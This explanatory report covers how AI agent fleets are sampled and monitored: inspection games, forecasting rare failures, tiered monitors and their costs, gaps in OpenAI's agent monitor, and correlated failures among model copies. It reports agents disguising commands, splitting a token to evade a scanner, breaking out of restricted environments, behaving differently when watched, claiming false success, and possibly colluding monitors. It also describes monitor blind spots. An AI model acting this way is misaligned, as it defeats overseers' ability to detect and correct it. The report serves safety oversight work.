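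Reviewers can select some runs more often than others. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that businesses choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets when they should choose based on risk. They point to network security, where companies log perhaps one packet of data in every 1,000. That rate works for finding patterns that involve many packets. With agents, a reviewer sampling at the same rate would read 10 transcripts out of 10,000 and have a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a single disastrous run.

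Suppose 500 of the 10,000 agents hold passwords to live systems, while the other 9,500 only search a fixed collection of documents. A simple random sample of 200 would include about 10 of the password holders. The reviewer could instead pick 150 password holders and 50 searchers at random. This would raise the chance of catching a disastrous run from 2 per cent to 30 per cent if it is among the password holders, but lower it to about 0.5 per cent if it is among the searchers.

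The reviewer then finds, say, 6 faulty runs among the 150 and 1 among the 50. Seven faults in 200 checks looks like a rate of 3.5 per cent, but the sample is full of risky runs and the fleet is not. To correct for this, the reviewer counts each transcript as many times as the number of runs it stands for, which is one divided by its chance of selection. Statisticians call this Horvitz–Thompson weighting:

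- Each password holder in the sample stands for 500 ÷ 150 runs, or 3.33, so 6 faults represent 20 faulty runs.
- Each searcher stands for 9,500 ÷ 50 runs, or 190, so 1 fault represents 190 faulty runs.

The estimate is 210 faulty runs, or 2.1 per cent. It is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many such samples. But it depends heavily on which runs are sampled. Without that one faulty searcher, it would have been 20 runs, or 0.2 per cent. The correction only works if every run has some chance of selection. If the reviewer had skipped the searchers altogether, no weighting could have accounted for their faults.

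The trade-off is the same when the sample contains no faults. By the rule of three, 150 clean password holders would allow up to 10 faulty runs among the 500. Fifty clean searchers would allow up to 570 among the 9,500, far more than the 150 that a simple random sample allows for the whole fleet. An operator who weights by risk learns less about the overall rate and more about the runs that could do the most harm. This is usually a good choice if the operator has correctly identified those runs.

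Mohl and colleagues used this method to test their AI reviewers. For each set of tasks, they aimed to have people check 25 transcripts that the AI reviewer had flagged and 25 that it had not, and then weighted the results. Even with the AI reviewer's flags to guide the search, they struggled to find 100 confirmed flaws.

### Checks that nobody can predict

This section has so far assumed that a fault is equally likely whether or not anyone is going to look. But a person who misuses agents may behave well when a check seems likely, and so may an agent that can tell when it is being watched. Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when a US government agency commissioned work on arms control inspections. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Chapter 51 Inspection games*, describe an inspection game as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate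 the data.

In the simplest case in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a bus passenger either pays the fare or risks a fine. If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, dodging costs, on average, €60 multiplied by the chance of a check. The two choices cost the same when that chance is 3 ÷ 60, or 5 per cent, so inspectors should check at least one passenger in 20. In general, the minimum checking rate is the fare divided by the fine.

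Munich was checking tickets at about the right rate, yet its inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers had learned to recognise them. Tests of AI models have a similar weakness. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to distinguish tests from real use, it correctly labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional test runs and wrongly labelled only about 5 per cent of real conversations as tests. A reviewer who samples ordinary runs after they finish avoids this problem, because nothing in a run shows whether someone will read its transcript later.

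The timing of inspections also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to inspect, against another party who can see each inspection happen. With one inspection, ten nights, and a penalty for getting caught as large as the reward for getting away with it, the inspector's best plan is to inspect on the first night with probability 1 in 11. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1 in 10 on the second night and keeps rising, to 1 in 3 on the ninth and certainty on the tenth. Overall, each of the first nine nights has a 1-in-11 chance of inspection, and the last has a 2-in-11 chance.

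Once the other party has seen the only inspection, nothing deters them on the remaining nights. An operator should therefore conceal when the night's checks are over, or always keep some in reserve. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector commits in advance to this random schedule, the other party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. So the operator can announce the overall plan, including how many runs it checks, provided that nobody can work out which runs those are.

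Deterrence also needs a penalty. In Avenhaus's model of arms control, a party obeys if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the chance of escape times the gain. With 2 per cent of runs checked, the penalty must be more than 49 times the gain. A penalty that large may be possible for a person or company that deploys agents, but it is hard to see what the penalty would be for an instance that will end in an hour anyway. For agents, unpredictable checks are more useful for keeping the sample representative than for deterrence. If agents behaved well only when they expected a check, the sample would have a lower rate of faults than the fleet, and every calculation above would be too optimistic.

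Avenhaus also reports that inspectors should put more effort where violators gain more, and that violations concentrate there too. This supports weighting checks by risk, but an operator who stopped checking low-risk runs would show everyone where they could misbehave without being checked.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A test that finds no failures may still show how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this information to predict failures among tens of thousands of queries from tests of a few hundred. The method starts with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model shows a certain behaviour in response to that query. A model that refuses a dangerous request today might comply once in 1,000 attempts, which a single refusal would not reveal.

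The researchers estimate this probability, p, for every query in the test. They convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values. They keep the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as the worst flood in a century, suggests that these points will often lie near a straight line. If the line is log(share) = a × score + b, then the score that one query in n exceeds is −(log n + b) ÷ a. Extending the line from 1 query in 100 to 1 in 10,000 gives a forecast for the worst query in a deployment of 10,000.

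Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests on 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that extrapolates from the whole range of scores. Their method also did better than the simpler one at forecasting how often models would choose power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answers to multiple-choice questions under many different instructions.

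An error of a factor of ten is large for a safety decision, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could mean a true rate of 1 in 100. The forecast is still much more informative than a sample with no failures. The researchers list other limits. They use only ten scores, so another test set could give a different line. They never forecast more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They also assume that real queries resemble the test queries, but an attacker who adapts will deliberately send different ones.

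The compute required is a further obstacle for agents. Jones and colleagues mostly read probabilities directly from the model, which takes little compute when the answer is short and fixed. For open-ended answers, they had to sample each query at least 100 times. Sampling 100 agent tasks this way would take at least 10,000 runs, as many as the whole fleet in the worked case.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious weakness. When they forecast how likely a model was to begin its reply to a toxic message with an offensive word, the method underestimated the risk for all eleven models they tried. They explain that if deployment includes a rare kind of query missing from the test set, the line describes only the common kinds. No forecaster can correct for this if the common queries carry little information about the rare one. They therefore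 train the model itself so that its worst failures fall closer to the line. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by 14 in a simple simulated maze with traps. On the toxic messages, the typical improvement was about threefold. The idea is promising, but they tested it on small models and have not shown that it works for agents with real tools.

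Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare failures by making them more common. They alter a model's internal signals to create an unsafe version, sample its answers, and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and they generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than they would have by repeatedly sampling the original model. They also found that rewording a query could change its risk by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one query is a poor guide to the risk of another.

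Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an older model and had a new model write the next reply, to forecast how often it would behave in certain ways. For behaviours whose rate later changed by at least half, the forecasts correctly predicted a rise or a fall 84 per cent of the time. Overall, though, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The forecast was too low mainly because the simulation did not match the real system closely enough. Agents are harder to simulate closely because one run can involve hundreds of tool calls. The researchers had another model imitate the tools, and when it had enough background information, its imitations fooled an AI judge about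 half the time, as often as if the judge had been guessing.

Williams and colleagues also calculated how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before they would miss it. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three gives a limit of roughly 1 in 230,000. They set theirs at 1 in 35,000 because they assumed their audit might miss a new behaviour that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is far rarer than either limit, and a simulation of a million conversations would include it less than 10 per cent of the time. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but this will not reveal failures that arise only when a new model has tools or abilities that the old conversations never required.

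## What does it cost to have AI check every run, and what does it miss?

Finding a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs means checking nearly every run, which only automated monitors can do. Having a large AI model read everything is expensive, so operators use cheap checks first and save the expensive ones for runs that look suspicious.

### From the log to a human reviewer

The operator begins by logging what each agent does, because a monitor can only check what is in the log. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients by verifying identities and pulling credit histories. They argue that recording and processing every reasoning step and tool call would become impractical, and that the record would be split among several companies that do not share data. They recommend logging less detail. This saves money, but the bank has to guess in advance which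 details would reveal a problem.

Next, a screen that uses little compute checks every run. It may be a small AI model or a probe, which is a simple formula applied to a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it writes). The model computes these anyway, so a probe adds almost no work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of a low-compute first screen to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, which quickly rejected most candidates and saved the heavier computation for the doubtful ones.

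A stronger model then reads the runs that the screen has flagged. Flagging a run doesn't block it, so the screen can raise many false alarms without interrupting anyone. But the screen must miss very few bad runs, because the stronger model reads only flagged runs. If the screen catches 95 per cent of bad runs and the stronger model recognises 95 per cent of those, together they catch about 90 per cent.

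Finally, a person reads whatever the stronger model considers serious and decides what to do. Leaving out the reviewer's time, the cost is:

overhead = cost of the screen + share of runs escalated × cost of the stronger check

Each cost is a fraction of the compute that the agents themselves use.

### How Anthropic cut the cost from 23 per cent to 1

Anthropic's classifiers have a narrower job than monitoring what agents do. They look for chats in which a user seeks help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version, which used one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies, added 23.7 per cent to the cost of computing, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated such costs from the average length of 1,000 randomly chosen exchanges on Claude's website.

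*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three later designs. Attackers had learned to make the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, which looked harmless to a classifier that read only the reply. The first design replaced the original pair of classifiers with a single one that read each reply together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50 per cent more to run.

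The second design put a small model, about a third as expensive, in front of this classifier. The small model passed about 10 per cent of traffic on to the classifier, and the total cost fell by a factor of 5.4. A newer, more efficient version of the main classifier cut the cost threefold by itself, so tiering and any other changes account for a factor of only 1.8. The small model processed all the traffic and made up 77 per cent of the new total cost.

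The third design replaced the small model with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. They ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. The system used 3.5 per cent as much computation as the first version, whose overhead was 23.7 per cent. That puts the new overhead at about 0.8 per cent, close to Anthropic's figure of roughly 1 per cent.

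The cheaper system was also harder to beat. People Anthropic invited to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first version.

An operator of agents shouldn't count on a compute overhead of only 1 per cent. If the probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5 per cent of traffic, a 1 per cent overhead means that the stronger check uses less than a fifth as much compute as the conversation it reads. A classifier that looks for one dangerous subject can be that small, but a monitor for agents has to recognise many kinds of misconduct over hundreds of steps, and to tell whether deleting a file is part of the task or a disaster. If investigating a run took as much compute as the run itself, the overhead would be 5.5 per cent at the same escalation rate, and 20 per cent if the probe escalated one run in five.

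### OpenAI's monitor for its own agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most powerful models at the time, read everything an agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. The system covered 99.9 per cent of this traffic, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. It had caught agents disguising commands to get past a check, calling other copies of a model to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

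SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of transcripts in five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, or about seven a day, which a small team can read properly. Many of these alerts came from OpenAI staff testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious problems such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims.

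OpenAI also said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test. For example, by the rule of three, a monitor that caught 30 out of 30 reported incidents could still be missing up to 10 per cent of similar ones. Employees also tend to report incidents that are easy to notice, and those are probably easy for a monitor to catch too.

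The March system reviewed sessions after they had ended, so it could not stop an agent partway through. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Classifiers now inspect a model's activations at every token it produces. They escalate possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity.

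If the system finds that an agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is sensible for cheap agents because pausing one by mistake usually does little harm.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains them by trial and error (reinforcement learning) or evaluates them with tools. It also requires the monitoring for every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says that by October the pipeline had four automated layers before the human response: probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. The system also covered some external deployments, according to webindia123's *OpenAI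 expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026).

In August OpenAI said that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much compute as running the models being monitored, though this varied substantially between workloads. On a run like GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 attack on the Zero Energy network, 20 per cent would be about $34, much less than paying an engineer to read a 15-hour transcript. The total bill is harder to judge. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers but did not say how much of its total compute it monitors.

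### Ninety real alerts among 10,000 false ones

Suppose a fleet completes 10 million runs, of which 100 are bad, and a monitor flags 90 per cent of the bad runs and 0.1 per cent of the good ones. Reviewers will get 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so less than 1 per cent of the alerts will be for bad runs. The monitor is right about 99.9 per cent of runs, but most of its alerts are false because there are 100,000 good runs for every bad one. This is called the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of all runs that are bad.

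If p is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alerts that are real = d × p ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

The table shows how the result depends on the false-alarm rate, with three minutes of reading for each alert.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Time to read every alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 100,000 | 0.09 per cent | 5,004 hours |
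| 0.1 per cent | 10,000 | 0.9 per cent | 505 hours |
| 0.01 per cent | 1,000 | 8 per cent | 55 hours |
| 0.001 per cent | 100 | 47 per cent | 10 hours |

These figures are optimistic because they keep detection at 90 per cent throughout. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score needed to trigger an alert, but then the monitor misses more bad runs.

Even with so many false alarms, the monitor is far better than random sampling. A reviewer who read 10,090 randomly chosen runs would most likely find no bad runs, while one who read the 10,090 alerts could find 90. The reviewer may not need to read every alert. A random sample of 334 alerts takes about 17 hours to read and has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad run. One example may be enough to find the fault if all the bad runs share it, but if they are unrelated accidents, reading only the sample will leave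 most of them undiscovered.

False alarms also accumulate over a long run. Anthropic's system refused 0.05 per cent of queries, which is very few for a chat service. If a monitor wrongly flagged the same share of an agent's steps, and its mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag about 10 per cent of 200-step runs. Mistakes tend to cluster, so the real share would probably be lower, but a rate that is acceptable for chats can still be much too high for agents.

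Checking every run would cost far more in compute than in reviewers' wages. At $100 an hour, reading all 10,090 alerts would cost about $50,000. If each run cost $20, nearly all of it for compute, a monitor that added 20 per cent would cost $40 million, or about $440,000 for each bad run detected. At 1 per cent, the figure would be about $22,000 per detection. Whether this is worth paying depends on how much damage a bad run can do. It would not be worth paying to catch runs that waste $5 each, but it might be for agents that could delete a hospital's records.

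Reviewers' time and attention are harder to find. If the alerts arrived evenly over five months, there would be about 67 a day. Reviewing them could take 34 hours of work every day if each took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI's rule for the most serious alerts allows. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts in corporate security centres already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71 per cent experience burnout. They also point out that some alerts need expert judgement, such as deciding whether an agent's rejection of a bank's client was defensible or discriminatory. A reviewer could rarely make that decision in three minutes.

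Choosing what to monitor by risk, as Srikumar and Nguyen recommend, also reduces false alarms. In the worked case, if only 500,000 of the 10 million runs can reach live systems and all 100 bad runs are among them, monitoring only those runs would still produce 90 real alerts. It would also cut false alarms from 10,000 to 500 and the compute bill by 95 per cent. This is a much bigger improvement than most operators could get by refining the monitor.

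Restricting what agents can reach has a similar effect, because it leaves fewer runs that could do serious harm. In reply to people who would restrict agents instead of monitoring them, Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions protect only against failures someone has predicted, which is a good reason to do both.

### Runs the monitor never reads

If a monitor detects 90 per cent of bad runs, that rate applies only to the runs it reads. In March, less than 0.1 per cent of OpenAI's traffic was not monitored, and most of that came from bespoke or local setups. But 0.1 per cent of 20 million transcripts is still 20,000. Unusual setups may also be riskier than average, because they are less likely to have the standard safeguards.

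One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, examined the system from inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They had access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They reviewed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, so they did not assess the August expansion.

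The gaps were larger than the March figure suggested. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports an estimate that 99.2 per cent of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, but only 75 to 94 per cent of traffic from all agents running on OpenAI's strongest models. The monitor did not cover reinforcement-learning runs when the review began, although other checks may have applied, since OpenAI says its earlier monitoring focused partly on the most advanced of these runs. The gaps also included the evaluation runs from which agents broke into Hugging Face that July.

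The monitor also missed about 10 per cent of eligible Codex traffic from May to July, because it skipped the events in which an agent condenses its full context to make room for more work. OpenAI staff found the problem before the review and fixed it during the review. The gap reduced actual coverage of Codex agents to about 89 per cent. If bad runs were spread evenly across monitored and unmonitored traffic, a monitor that detects 90 per cent of the bad runs it reads would then catch about 80 out of 100.

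Another gap was that the monitor ran only when an agent handed control back to its user, so an agent that kept working could put off the check indefinitely. Rein and Kaufman could not establish whether any agent had done so. The delay would matter little for a five-minute task, but an agent that works for days could finish doing harm before its first check.

OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups have not evaluated that claim. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced in November that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its safeguards and monitoring. Coverage is a good thing for outsiders to check because they can count it. The operator can compare the servers' record of all model use with the list of transcripts the monitor has read, and any run missing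 from the list is a gap.

### Harm spread over many steps or many runs

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm, because each step may look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a piece of text that works like a password. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran, so the text the scanner checked never contained the whole token.

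OpenAI paused the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run as it develops and can stop the run to alert the user. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

One of those misses was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out before running. Low severity is a fair description of that outcome, but the same command might run next time. The replays also came from misconduct that OpenAI already knew about. Zvi Mowshowitz points out on the blog thezvi that if the model had escaped its restrictions for other reasons, nobody might have found out. He also objects that the safeguards mostly catch attempts without removing whatever makes the model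 try. That is a fair criticism of relying on a monitor for long, though OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better.

Reading a whole run costs more than checking one action, and it still cannot reveal harm spread across several runs. If 1,000 agents each download a few hundred files from the same small website, every transcript looks ordinary, but the combined traffic crashes the website. Similarly, one agent may copy a customer list into a shared folder for a good reason, and another may then publish the folder without knowing the list is in it.

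To find such cases, the monitor has to compare runs, and 10,000 runs form about 50 million pairs. That is too many for a model to read, but an operator can group runs that used the same account, folder or website, for example, and check each group's combined activity. This works only if the logs include those details, so a bank that logs less to save money may be unable to do it. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared log format that covers which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. That would also allow runs to be linked across companies.

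### Agents that behave differently when watched

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how easily monitors can catch advanced models doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), mentions that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

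This makes a monitor's detection rate hard to measure. If an agent recognises a test and behaves well, the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect real misconduct. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. The audits don't depend on staged tests, but bad runs are so rare that audits can't easily find them. In the worked case, the monitor misses 10 bad runs among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. A reviewer would have to read about 2.6 million unflagged runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10.

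Agents that avoid misconduct when monitored do less harm, but they make gaps in coverage more dangerous. Suppose a monitor reads 90 per cent of runs and detects 90 per cent of the bad ones it reads. It would catch 81 of every 100 bad runs if misconduct were spread evenly, but only 45 if agents could tell when they were unmonitored and committed half of their misconduct then.

### Would a model report its own kind?

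AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that operators typically use one advanced AI model to monitor another. Critics of OpenAI's March system objected that if a model began to scheme, a monitor running on the same model might decide not to report it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but said that OpenAI checks every transcript several times with different monitors, including older models.

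The researcher still favoured the most powerful models as the main monitors, partly because the most common misconduct so far came from agents obsessed with completing their tasks. This is reasonable for now, because a monitor with the same obsession would focus on its own task of reporting misconduct. The argument would fail if models began to share aims that lasted beyond a single task, and overseers could not tell from the monitors' reports alone whether this had happened.

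Older models are less likely to share a new model's aims, but they are less able to follow what it does. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of bad runs would together miss only 1 per cent if their errors were unrelated, but models with similar training share some of their errors. A second monitor also takes more compute. If either monitor can raise an alert, false alarms in the worked case could nearly double to 20,000.

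A probe reads a model's activations, so it does not rely on the model to report anything. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which helps explain why combining a probe with a classifier worked so well. The probe was not fully independent, though, because it was trained on examples scored by a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, the model whose activations it read. In a tiered system, a stronger model can also dismiss a probe's alert before any person sees it. An operator could guard against this by having people read some of the runs that the probe scored as most suspicious but the stronger model cleared.

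## Why do identical copies fail together?

Instances of one model share their weights, and usually their instructions and tools, so a mistake that one makes under some condition is likely in the others too. This doesn't change the average number of failures, but in the worst cases many more instances fail at once. The operator also learns less from each additional transcript.

### Faults, triggers and influence

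Suppose a model misreads dates written with the day first. Every instance has this fault, but it causes errors only when an instance reads such a date. If these dates are scattered among 10,000 tasks, a few instances fail each night. If a large supplier switches its invoices to day-first dates, thousands of instances fail on the same morning. Identical copies fail together when something triggers their shared fault in many of them at once.

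A trigger can also do damage when the model has no particular fault. If a database that every agent relies on starts returning wrong prices, even agents running on a different model will make the same bad purchases. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) lists several common shocks, including a bad model update and a "universal prompt injection", a planted instruction that works on every agent that reads it.

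Copies can also fail one after another, when one agent passes on a wrong result and the next treats it as correct. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a cascading reliability failure, and warns that agents built on the same model are less able to correct the error because they share blind spots. The size of a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If the average is one half, a single error leads to two failures in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). At 0.9 it leads to ten, and above 1 it can spread through the whole fleet. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* says that dividing the fleet into separate segments and mixing models can keep cascades small.

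An operator with 1,000 failed runs needs to know which of these things happened, because each needs a different fix. The operator may have to correct the model, repair a database, or remove a false result that agents have already copied into their notes. To narrow down the cause, the operator can rerun a few of the failed tasks on a different model. If they still fail, the cause is probably in the tools, the data or the instructions.

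### Ten failures a night, or 10,000 at once

If a fleet completes 10,000 runs a night and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, an average of 10 will fail each night, however strongly the failures are correlated.

If the runs fail independently, the number of failures per night stays near the average. It is between 4 and 16 on about 96 per cent of nights, and a night without any failures comes about once in 60 years. If the runs are completely correlated, all 10,000 fail on one night in 1,000 and none fail on the other 999, so an operator could go two and a half years without seeing a problem.

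In most fleets, the correlation ρ between two runs is somewhere between 0, which means their failures are unrelated, and 1, which means they always fail together. A fleet with ρ = 0.1 might have no failures on 99 nights out of 100 and about 1,000 on the other night, when some condition makes many runs fail at once. The average is still 10 failures a night. This fleet has a 40 per cent chance of going 90 nights in a row without a failure, which would be practically impossible if the runs were independent.

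Correlation also reduces what an operator can learn from a given number of runs. Count a failure as 1 and a success as 0, and let σ² be the variance of one run's result. When the operator averages n runs, each run contributes its own variance, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes ρσ². Dividing the sum by n² gives:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

An average of m independent runs has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

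effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of failures per night | Effective size of 10,000 runs | Effective size of 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 32 | 99 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 316 | 1 | 1 |

When the correlation between runs (ρ) is 0.1, 10,000 runs give about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the first 200 give nearly all of it. No number of runs can give more information than 1/ρ independent runs.

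### Sample conditions as well as copies

A random sample of last night's runs is reliable for that night, but it is a poor guide to other nights because the copies' failures are correlated. Suppose a reviewer has time to read about 10,000 transcripts from the fleet with one bad night in 100. Reading every transcript from a single night gives a 1 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Reading 33 from each of 300 nights takes about the same time and gives a 95 per cent chance.

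Operators can rarely wait 300 nights, but they can vary the conditions in their tests. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares 16 models on clean versions of tasks and on versions with added hazards. When software faults were added, agents mishandled them in 49.7 per cent of runs. The rate in the clean versions was zero because they had no such faults to mishandle, so no number of extra clean runs would have revealed the problem. False claims of success rose from 27 per cent of runs in the clean versions to 61 per cent with several hazards together. Nearly a fifth of the failures in these combined tests appeared in none of the matching tests with a single hazard, so testing hazards one at a time is not enough.

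By the formula, 200 runs under one condition have an effective size of 9.6 at ρ = 0.1. Splitting them into 20 runs under each of ten unrelated conditions raises the effective size to 69. Choosing the conditions is the hard part, because the operator has to guess what might matter, such as a failing tool, an unusual file format or the end-of-month rush.

Shared failures can be easier to investigate and repair than unrelated ones. When 1,000 runs fail for the same reason, a reviewer who understands one failure can explain the rest, and one repair works for every copy. The reviewer should still read more than one transcript before assuming a single cause. Even if 20 failed runs chosen at random all have the same cause, up to about 15 per cent of the others could have a different one, by the rule of three.

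### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have dealt with shared failure for decades, because their safety systems rely on backups. Suppose a plant has two pumps but needs only one, and each fails to start one time in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both pumps would fail one time in a million. But debris in the water or a bad maintenance procedure can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

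The beta-factor model is the simplest way to allow for it. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from shared causes, and that the rest are its own. If p is the chance that one unit fails, then:

chance that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.1, the first term is 1 in 10,000 and the second is less than 1 in a million. The pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if the pumps failed independently. Adding a third pump hardly helps, because in this model a common cause disables every unit in the group, according to *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from the software company PTC.

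The same model can describe the fleet. With β = 0.1, about nine runs a night fail for reasons of their own, and on one night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years, a shared cause makes every run fail. The average is again 10 failures a night, and the correlation between two runs, ρ, is again about 0.1. In the earlier example, however, the operator has 1,000 failures every few months. Because ρ is about the same in both cases, an operator also needs to know how many runs tend to fail together.

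Nuclear records suggest that common-cause failures usually don't disable every unit. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 405 common-cause events in the US regulator's database from 1997 to 2020, of which 69 were complete. Analysts of American plants now mostly use more detailed methods such as the alpha-factor model, which separately estimates how often a failure involves exactly one unit, exactly two, and so on. For one type of motor-driven pump failure, both pumps in a pair fail in an estimated 1.1 per cent of all failure events, but in 3.5 per cent of those with an environmental cause.

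Those percentages are probably far too low for AI instances, because pumps wear out at different rates, whereas instances have identical weights and no moving parts. An AI operator will also struggle to estimate its own β. Ma and colleagues, who use 15 years of records, worry that even the nuclear industry is running short of data, because common-cause events fell from about 33 a year around 2000 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. An operator that changes its model every few months has much less time to collect data, and each new model may fail in new ways.

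### Programs written separately, with the same mistakes

If copies share faults, an obvious remedy is to use different versions. Software engineers tried this with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more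 versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one version. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This mistake made each of the four versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail on the same test only eight times. Other programmers forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. How much the failures from a shared mistake overlap therefore depends on the rest of each program.

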